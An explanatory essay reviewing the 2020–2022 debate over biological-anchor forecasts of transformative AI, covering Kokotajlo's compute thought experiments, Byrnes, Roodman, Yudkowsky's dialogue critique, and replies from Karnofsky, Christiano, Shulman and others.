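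For Amp(GPT-7), the developers build a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, more than 500,000 times as many as GPT-3. Copies of the model work as an organisation, dividing a task into smaller tasks, doing them and combining the results. The developers run 50,000 such organisations for 100 million steps each, keep the best, vary them and repeat the process 50,000 times. Kokotajlo calculated a total of about 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP, but a commenter pointed out that he had counted only one word fragment per step, which was unrealistically low.

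Crystal Nights, named after a short story, repeats evolution in a virtual world. Cotra estimated that evolution took 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the developers would need to be a million times more efficient. Kokotajlo thought this might be possible if they started with large-brained land animals, made big brains easier to maintain and bred directly for intelligence. He compared this to how much faster people bred dogs than evolution produced wolves.

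Skunkworks applies the extra computation to engineering. NASA had already flown antennas designed by an evolutionary search program. In tests, a pair of these antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of the contractor's conventional antennas. A trillion-fold increase in computation would allow simulations a million times more detailed, with a thousand variations of each design in each of a thousand rounds.

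The last project, Neuromorph, starts from a brain scan. Developers fill in the missing details at random, within biological limits, and simulate the result with a detailed model of each neuron. A simulated year takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, so they can test 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations and keep adjusting the simulation towards whatever works.

Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that at least something in this imagined world would be transformative. He said he would give 99% if he ignored other people's doubts and his own possible blind spots. He estimated that Cotra's distribution gave about 50%, by measuring her graph with a ruler.

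He then calculated that raising the 50% to 80% would move the median from about 2050 to about 2040. If the distribution below 10³⁵ FLOP keeps the same shape, every probability there grows by a factor of 1.6, so the point that used to mark 30% now marks 48%. In Cotra's spreadsheet, the forecast reached 30% a little after 2040. Assuming that chips would keep getting cheaper at their faster historical rate moved the median only to about 2045.

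Kokotajlo thought even this understated the change, because the adjusted distribution drops sharply at 10³⁵ FLOP. Someone confident that a trillion-fold increase would be enough should usually think that a somewhat smaller one might be enough too. The five projects don't establish that, however, because he deliberately designed them for twelve extra orders of magnitude rather than six. Cotra projected that cheaper chips, better methods and larger budgets would together be equivalent to a trillion-fold increase only around 2050. A reader could therefore accept that 10³⁵ FLOP was enough, doubt that anything much smaller was, and keep the same median.

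Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation Cotra had used, later gave a 65% chance that twelve extra orders of magnitude of computation would be enough for transformative AI, and a 25% chance that six would be. Kokotajlo believed that if six were enough, transformative AI would arrive by 2030. Much of the disagreement about near dates was therefore about whether six would be enough, which Kokotajlo's thought experiment addressed only indirectly.

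Shah doubted Neuromorph in particular. He estimated that applying the same procedure to a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, would cost about $3 if each test simulated one day, and he asked why nobody had produced a convincing artificial worm. Kokotajlo answered that worms might be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually, while the human genome is far too small to do that for a human brain. Shah replied that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost to only $300. He expected researchers to find many details unspecified, such as how to connect the neurons and inputs, and to get gibberish. For the other projects, he relied on Cotra's reasoning that human designs are often worse than evolution's.

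An aerospace engineer raised a similar problem for Skunkworks. Many simulations are limited by missing measurements, such as how fuel sloshes in zero gravity, which faster computers don't supply. Kokotajlo accepted that this could undermine the project. Another reader complained that the post listed huge quantities of computation without showing what abilities they would produce. Kokotajlo said he had an argument, based on the steady improvement of models as they grew, but had left most of it out for lack of space and because he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI. Without that argument, readers had to judge the projects largely by intuition. An early poll under the post supported his view, which surprised him, but he later met several people who put the chance below 80%.

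### The case for a single human lifetime

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, considered a route to a much smaller requirement. He assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people could understand this algorithm, and that they would discover it before anyone reached transformative AI another way. He didn't fully believe these assumptions and offered no evidence for them, but he wanted to know what would follow if they were true.

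The 10²⁴ FLOP of computation in a human lifetime would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra had multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000, partly because existing AI needed far more experience than a person. This reason does not apply in Byrnes's scenario, because a machine running the brain's algorithm should learn from about as little data as the brain does.

Byrnes also thought the multiplication counted the inferiority of human engineering twice. Carlsmith's figure was for the computer operations needed to do a brain's work, so it already accounted for the disadvantages of using silicon. He gave electricity as a comparison. A computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second might use 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times as much as a brain, but nobody would multiply that by another thousand because human inventions are generally less efficient than natural ones.

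The true factor might even be below one. If thirty neurons in a ring produce a regular rhythm, a programmer can calculate the same wave with one line of code instead of simulating every neuron. Byrnes thought it plausible (a probability above about 25%) that training would cost less than $10 million and that developers would have mature systems within ten years of understanding the algorithm. Deep learning had taken about seven years to get from AlexNet to large language models, and much of its equipment and expertise would carry over.

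This also weakened Cotra's argument that someone would already have built transformative AI if it were so cheap, because companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. But Byrnes's ten years start at the discovery, which he did not date, so his argument could not produce a median date. In the comments he agreed that he was defending only the step from the assumptions to the conclusion.

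Cotra had once used a figure closer to his. A reader remembered a February 2020 presentation in which her combined distribution had two separate peaks. She explained that the lifetime anchor had then assumed about one human lifetime of computation. She had since raised this to a thousand lifetimes because one seemed much less likely, and the change had smoothed the early peak into a modest bump.

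### A review that readers could not see

David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, had reviewed an earlier version of the report in April 2020, but his review was added to a public folder only in September 2022. He objected mainly to the way Cotra combined the anchors. He argued that they contradict each other even though they are all supposed to measure the same thing, and that averaging them discards the information that they ought to agree.

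Suppose one estimate centres on 10²⁸ FLOP and another, equally uncertain, on 10³⁸. Averaging the two distributions, as Cotra did, leaves a peak around each. If they are independent measurements of one quantity, the standard Bayesian method is to multiply them, which gives a single peak around 10³³, even if neither estimate made that value likely. Roodman wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way of reconciling the anchors rather than apply this rule mechanically.

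When Roodman's review came out, several EA Forum readers defended Cotra. They said that the anchors were rival hypotheses about what the first transformative model would be like, and that a short-horizon model and a long-horizon one could not both need the least compute to train. If so, averaging the anchors is correct. This answers the mathematical objection, but not Roodman's wider point that a better theory might replace several of the anchors with one. He preferred a model with two levels of training, in which a lifetime of learning corresponds to training one neural network and evolution corresponds to researchers' search for a good design.

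Byrnes had suggested much the same comparison in his comments on the genome anchor, and guessed that finding a good design might take only 10 to 100 full training runs. Forum readers could take this as one outsider's idea, since they could not know that an economist at Open Philanthropy had raised a similar objection before the draft was posted. A comment under the draft did link to a model Roodman had built in Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain numbers.

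## Yudkowsky's case against biological forecasts, December 2021

The critics who had responded to Cotra by late 2021 mostly wanted a better version of her model, but Yudkowsky wanted readers to discard it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argued that calculations based on biology can't give a useful date for AGI, and also that Cotra's date was too late. He ran these two claims together for most of the text and separated them only after one of his characters pointed out that they conflict.

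The text is about 20,000 words long. A character named Eliezer argues with one forecaster after another, from 1988 to 2020. The last of them, OpenPhil, defends Cotra's report in lines that Yudkowsky wrote. Eliezer admits that some of OpenPhil's objections have force. Another character, Humbali, keeps asking Eliezer what happens if he is wrong, and does badly in every exchange.

Yudkowsky thought some facts about the future were predictable. He was confident that someone would eventually build AGI, because brains prove that general intelligence is possible and researchers kept making progress towards it. But he thought the date was harder to predict, just as it is harder to predict that a serious pandemic will start in November 2019 than to expect one at some point.

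### Three quantities, one graph

Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on three things. The first is how much computing power people have, which has grown so steadily that a forecaster can extend the graph. The second is how much people know about building minds, which nobody knows how to measure. The third is how much computing power it takes to build AGI at any given level of knowledge, which people know almost nothing about.

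Yudkowsky expected AGI eventually because knowledge tends to accumulate, so the computing power needed to build it should fall over time while the computing power available rises. At some point the available power will be enough. But a forecaster who can estimate only one of these trends can't tell when they will cross, however careful the estimate.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ required to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true, and someone estimates that destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200 and that the smartest living people have about 190. The ten-point gap would then close in 15 years. This forecast is worthless because the 200 was a guess with no evidence for it, and combining several such guesses or putting wide error bars around them would not help. He thought Cotra's estimates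 of the training requirement had the same defect.

Armstrong and Sotala had made a milder version of this argument in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which reviewed decades of predictions and found many that inferred the arrival of AI directly from faster chips. They wrote that this inference holds only if the forecaster shows that AI requires no new insights, and that forecasters often skipped this step.

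Cotra had partly addressed this. She was 80% confident that the methods of 2020 would be enough with the computation in her long-horizon anchor or less. Yudkowsky thought that the kind of model she described probably wouldn't reach human intelligence at all. Building larger neural networks could settle that disagreement. His more general point, that nobody knew how much computation was needed, would stand even if he was wrong about neural networks.

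### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argued that forecasters who compare the computation of brains and computers rely on an inference that would also work for energy if it were generally valid. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes from this that AGI will need about 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power.

The comparison looks silly for energy because people know that neurons use it to pump charged atoms back across their membranes, while chips use it to switch transistors. Nobody knows in similar detail how a brain uses its computation or how the first AGI will use its own. Yudkowsky expected that learning those details would show the two to be just as hard to compare, and he thought forecasters should take this into account in advance.

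Yudkowsky did describe some differences between brains and chips. Few neurons can fire more than about 200 times a second, and a rule of thumb in neuroscience holds that anything a brain does at the speed of perception takes at most 100 steps in a row. A chip can do a billion steps in a row every second. A fast machine that takes one step at a time can imitate many slow ones working side by side, but the reverse isn't generally true, so some tasks that take a brain a lot of computation should take a chip much less. Precise machines can also imitate noisy ones more easily than the other way round.

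Yudkowsky added that evolution had not had long to make general intelligence efficient. He estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows. An enzyme that produces fuel for cells may be close to 100% efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old. He was therefore very confident that a mind as capable as a person's could run on fewer operations than a brain uses.

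This supports a claim about what is possible. The first developers of AGI may be much less skilled than the best possible ones. Yudkowsky accepted that they might use either more computation than a brain or less, but he denied that the brain's level of computation was a sensible middle estimate.

Yudkowsky's comparison with energy works best against someone who simply equates a brain with a computer. Cotra had tried to estimate how computation in a brain converts to computation in a machine, and had given wide ranges for the answer. Narrower ranges would not have satisfied Yudkowsky, because he thought the amount of computation in a brain had no bearing on when advanced AI would arrive.

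Computation is probably a better guide to intelligence than energy use is. A neural network usually improves with more training, but not from running on chips that waste more electricity. Cotra's anchors needed only a loose connection between computation and intelligence to have some value, but Yudkowsky's argument shows that she hadn't established how loose it was.

### The forecasts that came before

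Yudkowsky presented Cotra's report as the latest in a series of biological forecasts. In 1988 Moravec calculated how much computer vision work the retina does, scaled this up to the whole brain and got 10 trillion operations per second. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character named Moravec expects supercomputers to reach that speed, and strong AI to follow, by about 2010. Yudkowsky praised the hardware forecast and said it came true in 2008, although *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) mentions several supercomputers that had already passed 10 trillion. People soon disputed whether the real Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010.

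By his own account, Moravec thought in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could deliver what he then estimated to be a brain's worth of computing in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he hoped for a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years, given the level of effort that weapons laboratories received. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 machine to have the necessary power by 2020 or 2030. The dates moved mainly because nobody was funding such projects, and he could not have predicted that by studying the retina.

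Ray Kurzweil, who came next, estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. He noted that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move these dates by only a few years, and the Moravec of the dialogue offers the same reassurance. This is true of the date the hardware arrives, because computing power grows exponentially, but it doesn't cover the time people need to work out how to use it. Kurzweil himself called the hardware necessary but not sufficient.

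Yudkowsky disagreed with Kurzweil mostly about how fast computers would improve after machines matched human intelligence. At a talk in about 2004, he asked why the old rate would hold for decades after that point, when such machines would soon be thinking thousands of times faster than people and could design better chips. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of the machines' faster research. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was treating the graph as a cause, when human researchers had produced the trend and it would change once they no longer did the work.

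The third precedent is an anonymous calculation from around 2006. Its author added up the computation that brains had done over the whole of evolution, got roughly 10⁴³ operations (Yudkowsky had forgotten the exact figure) and concluded that AGI was a long way off. This included the computation needed to find the right program, which Moravec had left out. Yudkowsky recalled dismissing the number at the time as absurdly large. He thought that repeating evolution was what someone would propose if they had no idea how to design a mind, and that almost any idea would require less computation. He hadn't foreseen that researchers would settle on gradient descent, now the standard method of training neural networks.

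Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated the anonymous author's mistake, with training runs in place of evolving animals. But three examples are not much evidence that a method "never works", and only Moravec's disputed date had passed by December 2021. Kurzweil's hardware date was two years away, and the anonymous calculation, as Yudkowsky reported it, gave no date. He did say that earlier failures justified suspicion of a new argument but couldn't refute it by themselves.

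Yudkowsky had also made a bad forecast. In 1999, at nineteen, he wrote that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to far surpass humanity was 2020. Luke Muehlhauser, who read his draft, thought he should acknowledge this. Yudkowsky did, but he disliked people who get something wrong when young and then assume nobody else can do better.

### Platt's law

Yudkowsky didn't think it was a coincidence that the report's median was thirty years away. He cited Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasters always predict strong AI thirty years from when they are writing.

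His source was an aside by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and mentioned Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty. To keep his own date from moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky considered this range a sensible way to state the forecast and said it was too early to judge. Yet Vinge wrote that he based his belief largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is much the same evidence that supported the forecasts Yudkowsky rejected.

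Armstrong and Sotala had tested a similar rule, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. They reduced 95 predictions to a single date each. Of the 62 by experts, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Old predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' figures weak evidence of a preference for that range. Forecasters do seem to favour one range, but it is nearer to 20 years than 30, and most of them chose dates outside it. A later survey, *Timelines to Transformative AI*, found that most recent medians were 10 to 40 years away and cited Platt's law as one reason to be cautious about the agreement. But that range is so wide that many honest estimates would fall in it too.

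In the dialogue, OpenPhil objects that a sound method could happen to give thirty years, and that the report tries to show that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have given a date around 2050. Platt's law can't answer this objection, because it describes forecasters' habits and can't show whether a particular calculation is right. The law matters more if the inputs are so uncertain that a forecaster can unintentionally arrive at whatever date feels reasonable. When OpenPhil explains that the report includes a best guess about algorithmic progress, Eliezer says he had been wondering which adjustable numbers had produced thirty years so exactly. The inputs were uncertain enough to allow this, since Cotra's own conservative and aggressive values gave very different dates.

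### Researchers look for cheaper routes

Yudkowsky's argument that the date was too late began with incentives. He did not believe anyone would carry out the enormous training run whose cost Cotra had calculated, because researchers want results sooner and for less money and would use the first cheaper method they found.

OpenPhil replies that the report already allows for this, since its compute requirement halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought a steady rate like that described people getting better at one method, and he expected them to change methods. Programmers in Moravec's time wrote a chess program and ran it without a long training phase, so Moravec had no reason to include training compute. In the same way, Cotra's parameter counts and training samples might not apply to the eventual form of AGI, which might even have an important part that wasn't a neural network.

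Yudkowsky added that Cotra would be wrong whether AGI arrived in 2025 or 2040. If it arrived in 2025, it might use methods that some researchers already knew, and her date would be far too late. If it arrived in 2040, fifteen more years of research would have produced methods whose compute requirements she hadn't estimated. This is a fair objection to her account of how AGI would arrive, but it does less to undermine her probabilities, because she had given AGI a nearly 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and had said that developers might well build it some other way.

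Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's rate of progress to the past. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, used the transformer, a network design from 2017. If the computation needed for a given result halves in about two years, researchers using only pre-transformer methods should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the computation. DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached professional level at Go about a decade after 2006. That is long enough for three or four halvings, so the methods of 2006 should have been enough to play professional Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. By 2021 the total improvement since 2006 would be about fiftyfold, so with fifty times the computation, researchers in 2006 should have been able to repeat anything that deep learning had achieved by 2021.

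He thought this was plainly false. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were only beginning to show how to train networks with several layers, and training a dozen layers was not yet feasible. The winning entry in 2007 for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models because nobody had a standard way to improve a single model by using much more computation. Researchers in 2006 would have had little use for fifty times as much computation.

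Nobody had run these tests, and Yudkowsky relied on readers to agree about the results. He also left a blank for OpenPhil's explanation of how its model fits the past, noting that he couldn't predict it. He did predict his own reply, that anyone can find a trend that fits once they know what happened.

The tests also differ from Hernandez and Brown's measurement of how much less computation later models needed to match AlexNet. Yudkowsky asked how much computation an old method would need to reach a level it had never reached, and no amount might be enough. Transformative AI is a case of this kind, because nobody had built it with the methods of 2020. Cotra had therefore taken her rate of progress from an easier problem. But if those methods could never have produced transformative AI, the missing ideas might also take longer to find than she allowed.

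### Can a useless forecast be too late?

OpenPhil's best objection uses this last possibility. If Cotra's training run would work at about the cost she calculated, her distribution is a soft upper bound. It is then predictably too late, since discovering cheaper methods could only bring AGI forward, but an upper bound is still informative. If the run might fail or cost far more than she thought, we learn very little from her forecast, but nobody can say that it is too late. OpenPhil asks Eliezer to choose between calling the forecast too late and calling it uninformative.

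The same difficulty comes up in an earlier exchange, as the objection that if human engineers predictably find more efficient methods than biology's, Yudkowsky's reasoning should have led him to tell Moravec in 1988 to expect AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky gives this objection some weight. He admits that he talked that way as a young man, and that he still has a T-shirt somewhere with "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on it. In hindsight, he thinks the right answer to Moravec was that nobody knew.

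Eliezer concedes that there is "some justice" in OpenPhil's demand. He now holds that the biological estimate is very weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Separately, he thinks the report's dates are too late, based on his own model. The two claims no longer conflict, but the second now depends entirely on his model. Without knowing that model, a reader who agreed to ignore the report would have no reason yet to expect AGI before 2050.

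Yudkowsky described only part of his own view. He thought that training huge networks had already removed much of the need for researchers to understand what they were building, and he was certain that more efficient methods existed. He also thought there were signs of rapid progress everywhere.

For readers who insisted on using biology, he offered a scale between two anchors that would at least let them account for changes in how much computation AI requires. The upper anchor is the 10⁴³ operations of evolution, and the lower is the computation needed to run one brain. He suggested that researchers in 1960 with an unlimited computer but no better ideas might have needed the full 10⁴³ operations to evolve a mind by trial and error. Gradient descent had since lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expected further discoveries to lower it more.

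Cotra's model included both ends of this scale, as its evolution and lifetime anchors, and its compute requirement also fell over time. A drop of ten orders of magnitude in sixty years is one halving every 1.8 years, only a little faster than the two to three years she assumed for most anchors. Another thirty years at that pace would cut the requirement by a factor of 100,000. She capped the reduction for her medium-horizon anchor at about 1,000 for the whole century, so she and Yudkowsky differ more over how far progress can go than over how fast it had been. Yudkowsky would not have approved of this calculation, because he advised against using the scale to work out a date and said it was only a way to help people who were making an error to make it less badly. His own anchor was an imaginary textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

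### What doubt does to a date

Humbali argues that Yudkowsky should move towards Cotra's forecast simply because he might be wrong. Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner, so he puts more probability on each of the coming years. His distribution therefore has lower entropy, meaning that the probability is less spread out. Humbali says that someone who doubts his own view should spread his probability out more, which moves the median later.

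Yudkowsky argued that spreading probability over later years makes a forecaster more confident that AGI won't come soon. His example was a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away. Under Humbali's rule, this forecast should be humbler than Cotra's because it is more spread out. But it implies about a 99% chance that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, which even Humbali calls overconfident.

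General doubt therefore doesn't favour later dates. One commenter pointed out that Cotra's forecast could easily be made both less certain and earlier by moving some of the probability from around 2050 to the next few years, where she had put very little. To shift a forecast in one direction, a forecaster needs a particular reason to think it is wrong in that direction. Yudkowsky had noticed that events happened more slowly than he expected, and for that reason he shifted his dates a little later, though not towards 2050 in particular.

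Humbali then says that Yudkowsky should give some weight to what other reasonable people believe. This is a better argument, because disagreement from well-informed people can be evidence that someone has missed something. Yudkowsky refused to change his view at all for this reason. He did not regard these people as his equals on the subject, and said he would listen to their arguments but did not count the fact that they held a different view as an argument. Readers who trusted his judgment less than he did had no reason to dismiss the disagreement. Yudkowsky made clear that Open Philanthropy had not argued like Humbali, but he had recently met an effective altruist who was puzzled, even offended, that he wasn't moving towards its forecast.

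### Predictions without a median

Yudkowsky gave no median date for AGI. He wrote that he had never tried to force himself to produce one, that naming years was bad for clear thinking, and that any number he stated might be worse than his unspoken intuition. He also worried about the effect of such dates on people's mental health. He would say only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050.

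OpenPhil asks where a forecaster should get a probability distribution if not from a model like Cotra's. Yudkowsky answers that the forecaster should use intuition and not expect it to be very good. He thought a long report full of alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty mainly made readers too confident in the result. Relying on intuition is awkward for a funder, because colleagues can't check one another's intuitions as they could check Cotra's spreadsheet.

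He did make several statements that later events could test:

- If developers took the exact design of the GPT models, enlarged it to Cotra's estimate of human size and trained it with existing methods, he mostly suspected that it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that it would behave as GPT-4, which did not yet exist, would behave, "but not much better".
- He did not expect much from mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a model into smaller parts and combines their work. He used it only as an example of the kind of advance that could upset Cotra's figures.
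- Deep learning would still be the leading method when AGI arrived only if AGI arrived early. In one passage he put this at before 2030, and in another at before about 2040, followed by three question marks.
- People should plan on at most two years' warning, and on less if they weren't watching closely. Two years before the end, he predicted, someone would publish another biological estimate that put AGI thirty years away.

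Yudkowsky's remark about mixture-of-experts is weaker evidence of his views than it looks. He wrote that he would not have drawn attention to the technique if he had thought it promising, because he did not want to help anyone build AGI sooner. Readers could reasonably wonder which ideas he did think promising, and whether he was withholding some of his reasons for expecting an earlier date.

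## Replies to Yudkowsky, December 2021 to February 2022

Most of the replies on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's own site, were critical. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, posted the highest-scoring comment, and Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers, also commented. Holden Karnofsky published a separate reply on 23 December 2021. All three defended computation as a basis for forecasts more than they defended 2050 as the date.

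### Bounding a date and pinpointing it

Karnofsky wrote that biological anchors influenced his view of timelines more than anything else except his trust in other people's judgment. He thought most of the critique attacked assumptions that Cotra had explicitly rejected. About half of his reply is quotations, because he had often been surprised by how badly people, including some he respected, described the texts they criticized.

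His main example was the assumption that developers will build transformative AI with deep learning. Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character treats this as almost certain. But Cotra had argued that by the time anyone can afford to train a brain-sized model, someone may well have built transformative AI by that route "or any cheaper route".

Karnofsky called this bounding the date, as opposed to pinpointing it. If a journey takes ten hours on foot, a traveller will probably arrive within ten hours, whether or not there is a bus. We would need to know about the bus to pinpoint the arrival. Yudkowsky had shown that nobody knew how developers would build AGI, which is a good objection to pinpointing. Karnofsky found only one passage in the critique that dealt with bounding, in which Yudkowsky says that an enlarged GPT would probably stop improving long before it reached human intelligence.

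Karnofsky's whole defence depends on whether methods close to existing ones could produce transformative AI, because an upper limit on how long it will take is no use if they can't. He agreed that the exact GPT design wouldn't produce it, but he thought something fairly close to it probably would, given enough computation and decades of further work on methods and training environments. He admitted that this was tentative, and he gave little argument for it beyond the record of deep learning so far.

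The strength of the lower bound depends on how likely the report's routes are to work. Cotra gave about a 10% chance that none of her anchors would be enough. If at least one is enough, her model gives roughly even odds that someone could afford a sufficient training run by 2050. A reader who gave the routes only a 30% chance of working would get about 15% from the same calculation. That is still a minimum for the probability of transformative AI by 2050, if nothing else causes delays, but it is too low to establish a median date. Yudkowsky could have accepted that minimum without changing his views.

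Repeating evolution is harder to dismiss, because evolution did produce intelligence. It would be the fallback if neural networks failed at every size, and under Cotra's assumptions there is about an even chance that someone could afford it by 2100. Relying on it would move the bound about fifty years later. Even the later bound assumes that researchers know how much detail a simulated world needs, and one commenter pointed out that they don't.

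Readers also disagreed about whether such a distant limit was useful. One calculated that a computer built around the Sun and running on its light could do roughly 10⁴³ operations a year, about what Yudkowsky's anonymous forecaster had estimated for evolution. Another imagined that every government banned training runs more than ten times larger than the current record, and that someone then proved a run a hundred times larger would produce human-level AI. This reader argued that the proof should make people expect AI sooner, even though nobody may do the larger run, because researchers often find ways to get the same result with a tenth of the compute. A reader who saw no use for the limit answered that reductions of many orders of magnitude come from replacing a method with an unrelated one, not from improving it, and that the old method can't be used to estimate how much compute the new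 one will need.

A third argument was that a forecaster with no other information should spread probability evenly over the orders of magnitude below the limit. Each order of magnitude gets 5% if there are twenty and 2.5% if there are forty. The limit therefore affects the forecast, but raising it by twenty orders of magnitude only halves the probability assigned to each.

Training a model also requires data, and a commenter who had worked on language benchmarks thought that suitable data might be as scarce as computation. The commenter also thought that nobody knew what data would teach a model general skills. The reply was that a company spending $10 billion on computation could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to produce data. The commenter doubted that money would help until researchers knew what data to ask for.

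### What Karnofsky conceded

Cotra treated her model's output as a rough central estimate, not an upper bound. She thought it was probably too late, for some of the same reasons as Yudkowsky, but then adjusted back toward later dates, partly because she felt that anyone predicting so large a change had a burden of proof. Some of her advisers still thought her probabilities were too low. The report gives no calculation for either adjustment, so Yudkowsky had reason to suspect that judgment rather than biology had settled the final date.

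Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, forty years after the report, but he knew several people who had studied the same analysis and expected transformative AI within fifteen years. He mentioned them to show that the report didn't push everyone towards one date. The disagreement also shows how little the report settled for people who came to it with different views.

His larger concession was that the report gave readers like Yudkowsky no reason to change their minds if they expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. He saw it mainly as a way to shift the views of people who assumed that AI was nowhere close, and to expose weak biological arguments for very early dates. His case against early dates rested mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them and, again, on the burden of proof. One reader replied that the burden is reversed when people decide what to do, because preparing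 too early usually does less harm than preparing too late.

In response to Yudkowsky's comparison with the brain's 20 watts, Karnofsky said he would have taken a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and no better measure had been available. Machines would also have needed to start showing insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and to start recognizing speech and images within a few orders of magnitude of a human brain's. He thought computation met these conditions but power did not. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the two comparisons are equally arbitrary, though it supports only a loose connection between computation and ability.

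Other readers disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is half a million times less efficient than physics allows. The LessWrong user jacob_cannell argued that cells copy DNA with no more than about ten times the minimum possible energy, and that brains are also much closer to the limit than Yudkowsky said. He would not have objected to an estimate of ten to a thousand times. Adele Lopez, another LessWrong user, objected that energy per operation was the wrong measure, because Yudkowsky's conclusion was about how many operations a mind needs. A calculator, for example, may use more energy per operation than a nerve impulse does, but it needs far fewer operations than a person to multiply two four-digit numbers. Yudkowsky's conclusion could therefore be right even if his figure was wrong.

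### Platt's law and Moravec's date

Karnofsky doubted Platt's law, the rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Matthew Barnett had drawn the thirty-year line on a graph of past predictions collected by AI Impacts, a research group, and thought it fitted well for a law that was half a joke. Karnofsky thought a proper trend line would put strong AI more than thirty years away.

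Barnett then fitted a line by least squares, the standard method, and agreed that Karnofsky was right. But a few very distant predictions can shift such a line a lot. When Barnett removed every prediction later than 2100, which he said he did "super arbitrarily", the law looked better, with a median of 25 years. The result depends too much on which predictions are included to show that Cotra's thirty years came from a common bias.

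Karnofsky's second answer was that "a few decades" had been a good guess for a long time. He understood Yudkowsky to expect AGI between about 2025 and 2040. If that was right, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was extremely good, considering that most people thought the idea could be ignored. On this view, Cotra should have been pleased to be compared with him.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the Moravec character predicts strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts", but it is doubtful that Moravec gave that date. The writer Gwern objected that Moravec had predicted only when the hardware would be cheap, in the 2020s, and had expected research to take off after that. Yudkowsky replied that this might be a revised forecast from 1998, made after ten more years had made the original look unlikely. Christiano called that uncharitable. He quoted a sentence in which Moravec expected a $10 million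 supercomputer to have enough computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Christiano took the forecast for AI itself to be somewhere between those years.

Kokotajlo looked at the 1988 book *Mind Children*, which predicts human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer within forty years and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty. A Social Science Research Council description of the book also mentions a "forty-year timetable". That points to about 2028 for the personal computer, with 2010 as the date for a supercomputer.

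Moravec also doesn't seem to have moved the date much by 1998. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec 1998) describes a slight rise in the estimated difficulty, partly offset by faster growth in computer power. Moravec later explained that he had raised his estimate for the brain tenfold, to 100 trillion operations per second, and still expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030. According to the preface, his one big near-term forecasting miss was mobile robots to help around the house, which still did not exist. The simpler cleaning, security and transport robots he had hoped would lead to them had found no market.

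The critics were probably right about this. If so, Yudkowsky's first example of a failed biological forecast hadn't failed by December 2021. This doesn't affect his argument that Moravec couldn't have known how much computation AI would need, because an unsound method can still give a good date. But Yudkowsky also wrote in the critique's title that the trick "never works", which is a claim about results. Christiano thought anyone making such a claim should compare the method with an alternative, and that biological forecasts had done fairly well by that standard. He considered Moravec's 1988 view more reasonable than Yudkowsky's views from ten years later.

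Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, defended Yudkowsky on this point. He had talked to several very successful forecasters and found that they could rarely explain their whole method, though their criticisms of other methods were still useful. Christiano accepted that people can know something is better without being able to describe it precisely, but he still thought the title was an overstatement.

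### Hardware, labour and chess

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Shulman made a more general case for forecasting from computation. The computation used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, but the number of people working in the field had grown by only a few. He argued that whatever had changed most probably explained most of the progress, so forecasters should give it most of their attention. More hardware also leads to better software, because researchers can run more experiments and try methods that only work on large machines.

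Shulman thought this gave a timeline its general shape. A forecaster could use evolution to rule out absurdly high compute requirements, give very little weight to brains smaller than an insect's, and spread the probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. Companies were getting through those orders of magnitude unusually fast because they were spending much more, so the next decade or so should get a large share of the probability. Later years should get less if chips stopped improving. This approach needs much less biology than Cotra's six anchors and doesn't require knowing how many parameters a transformative model has.

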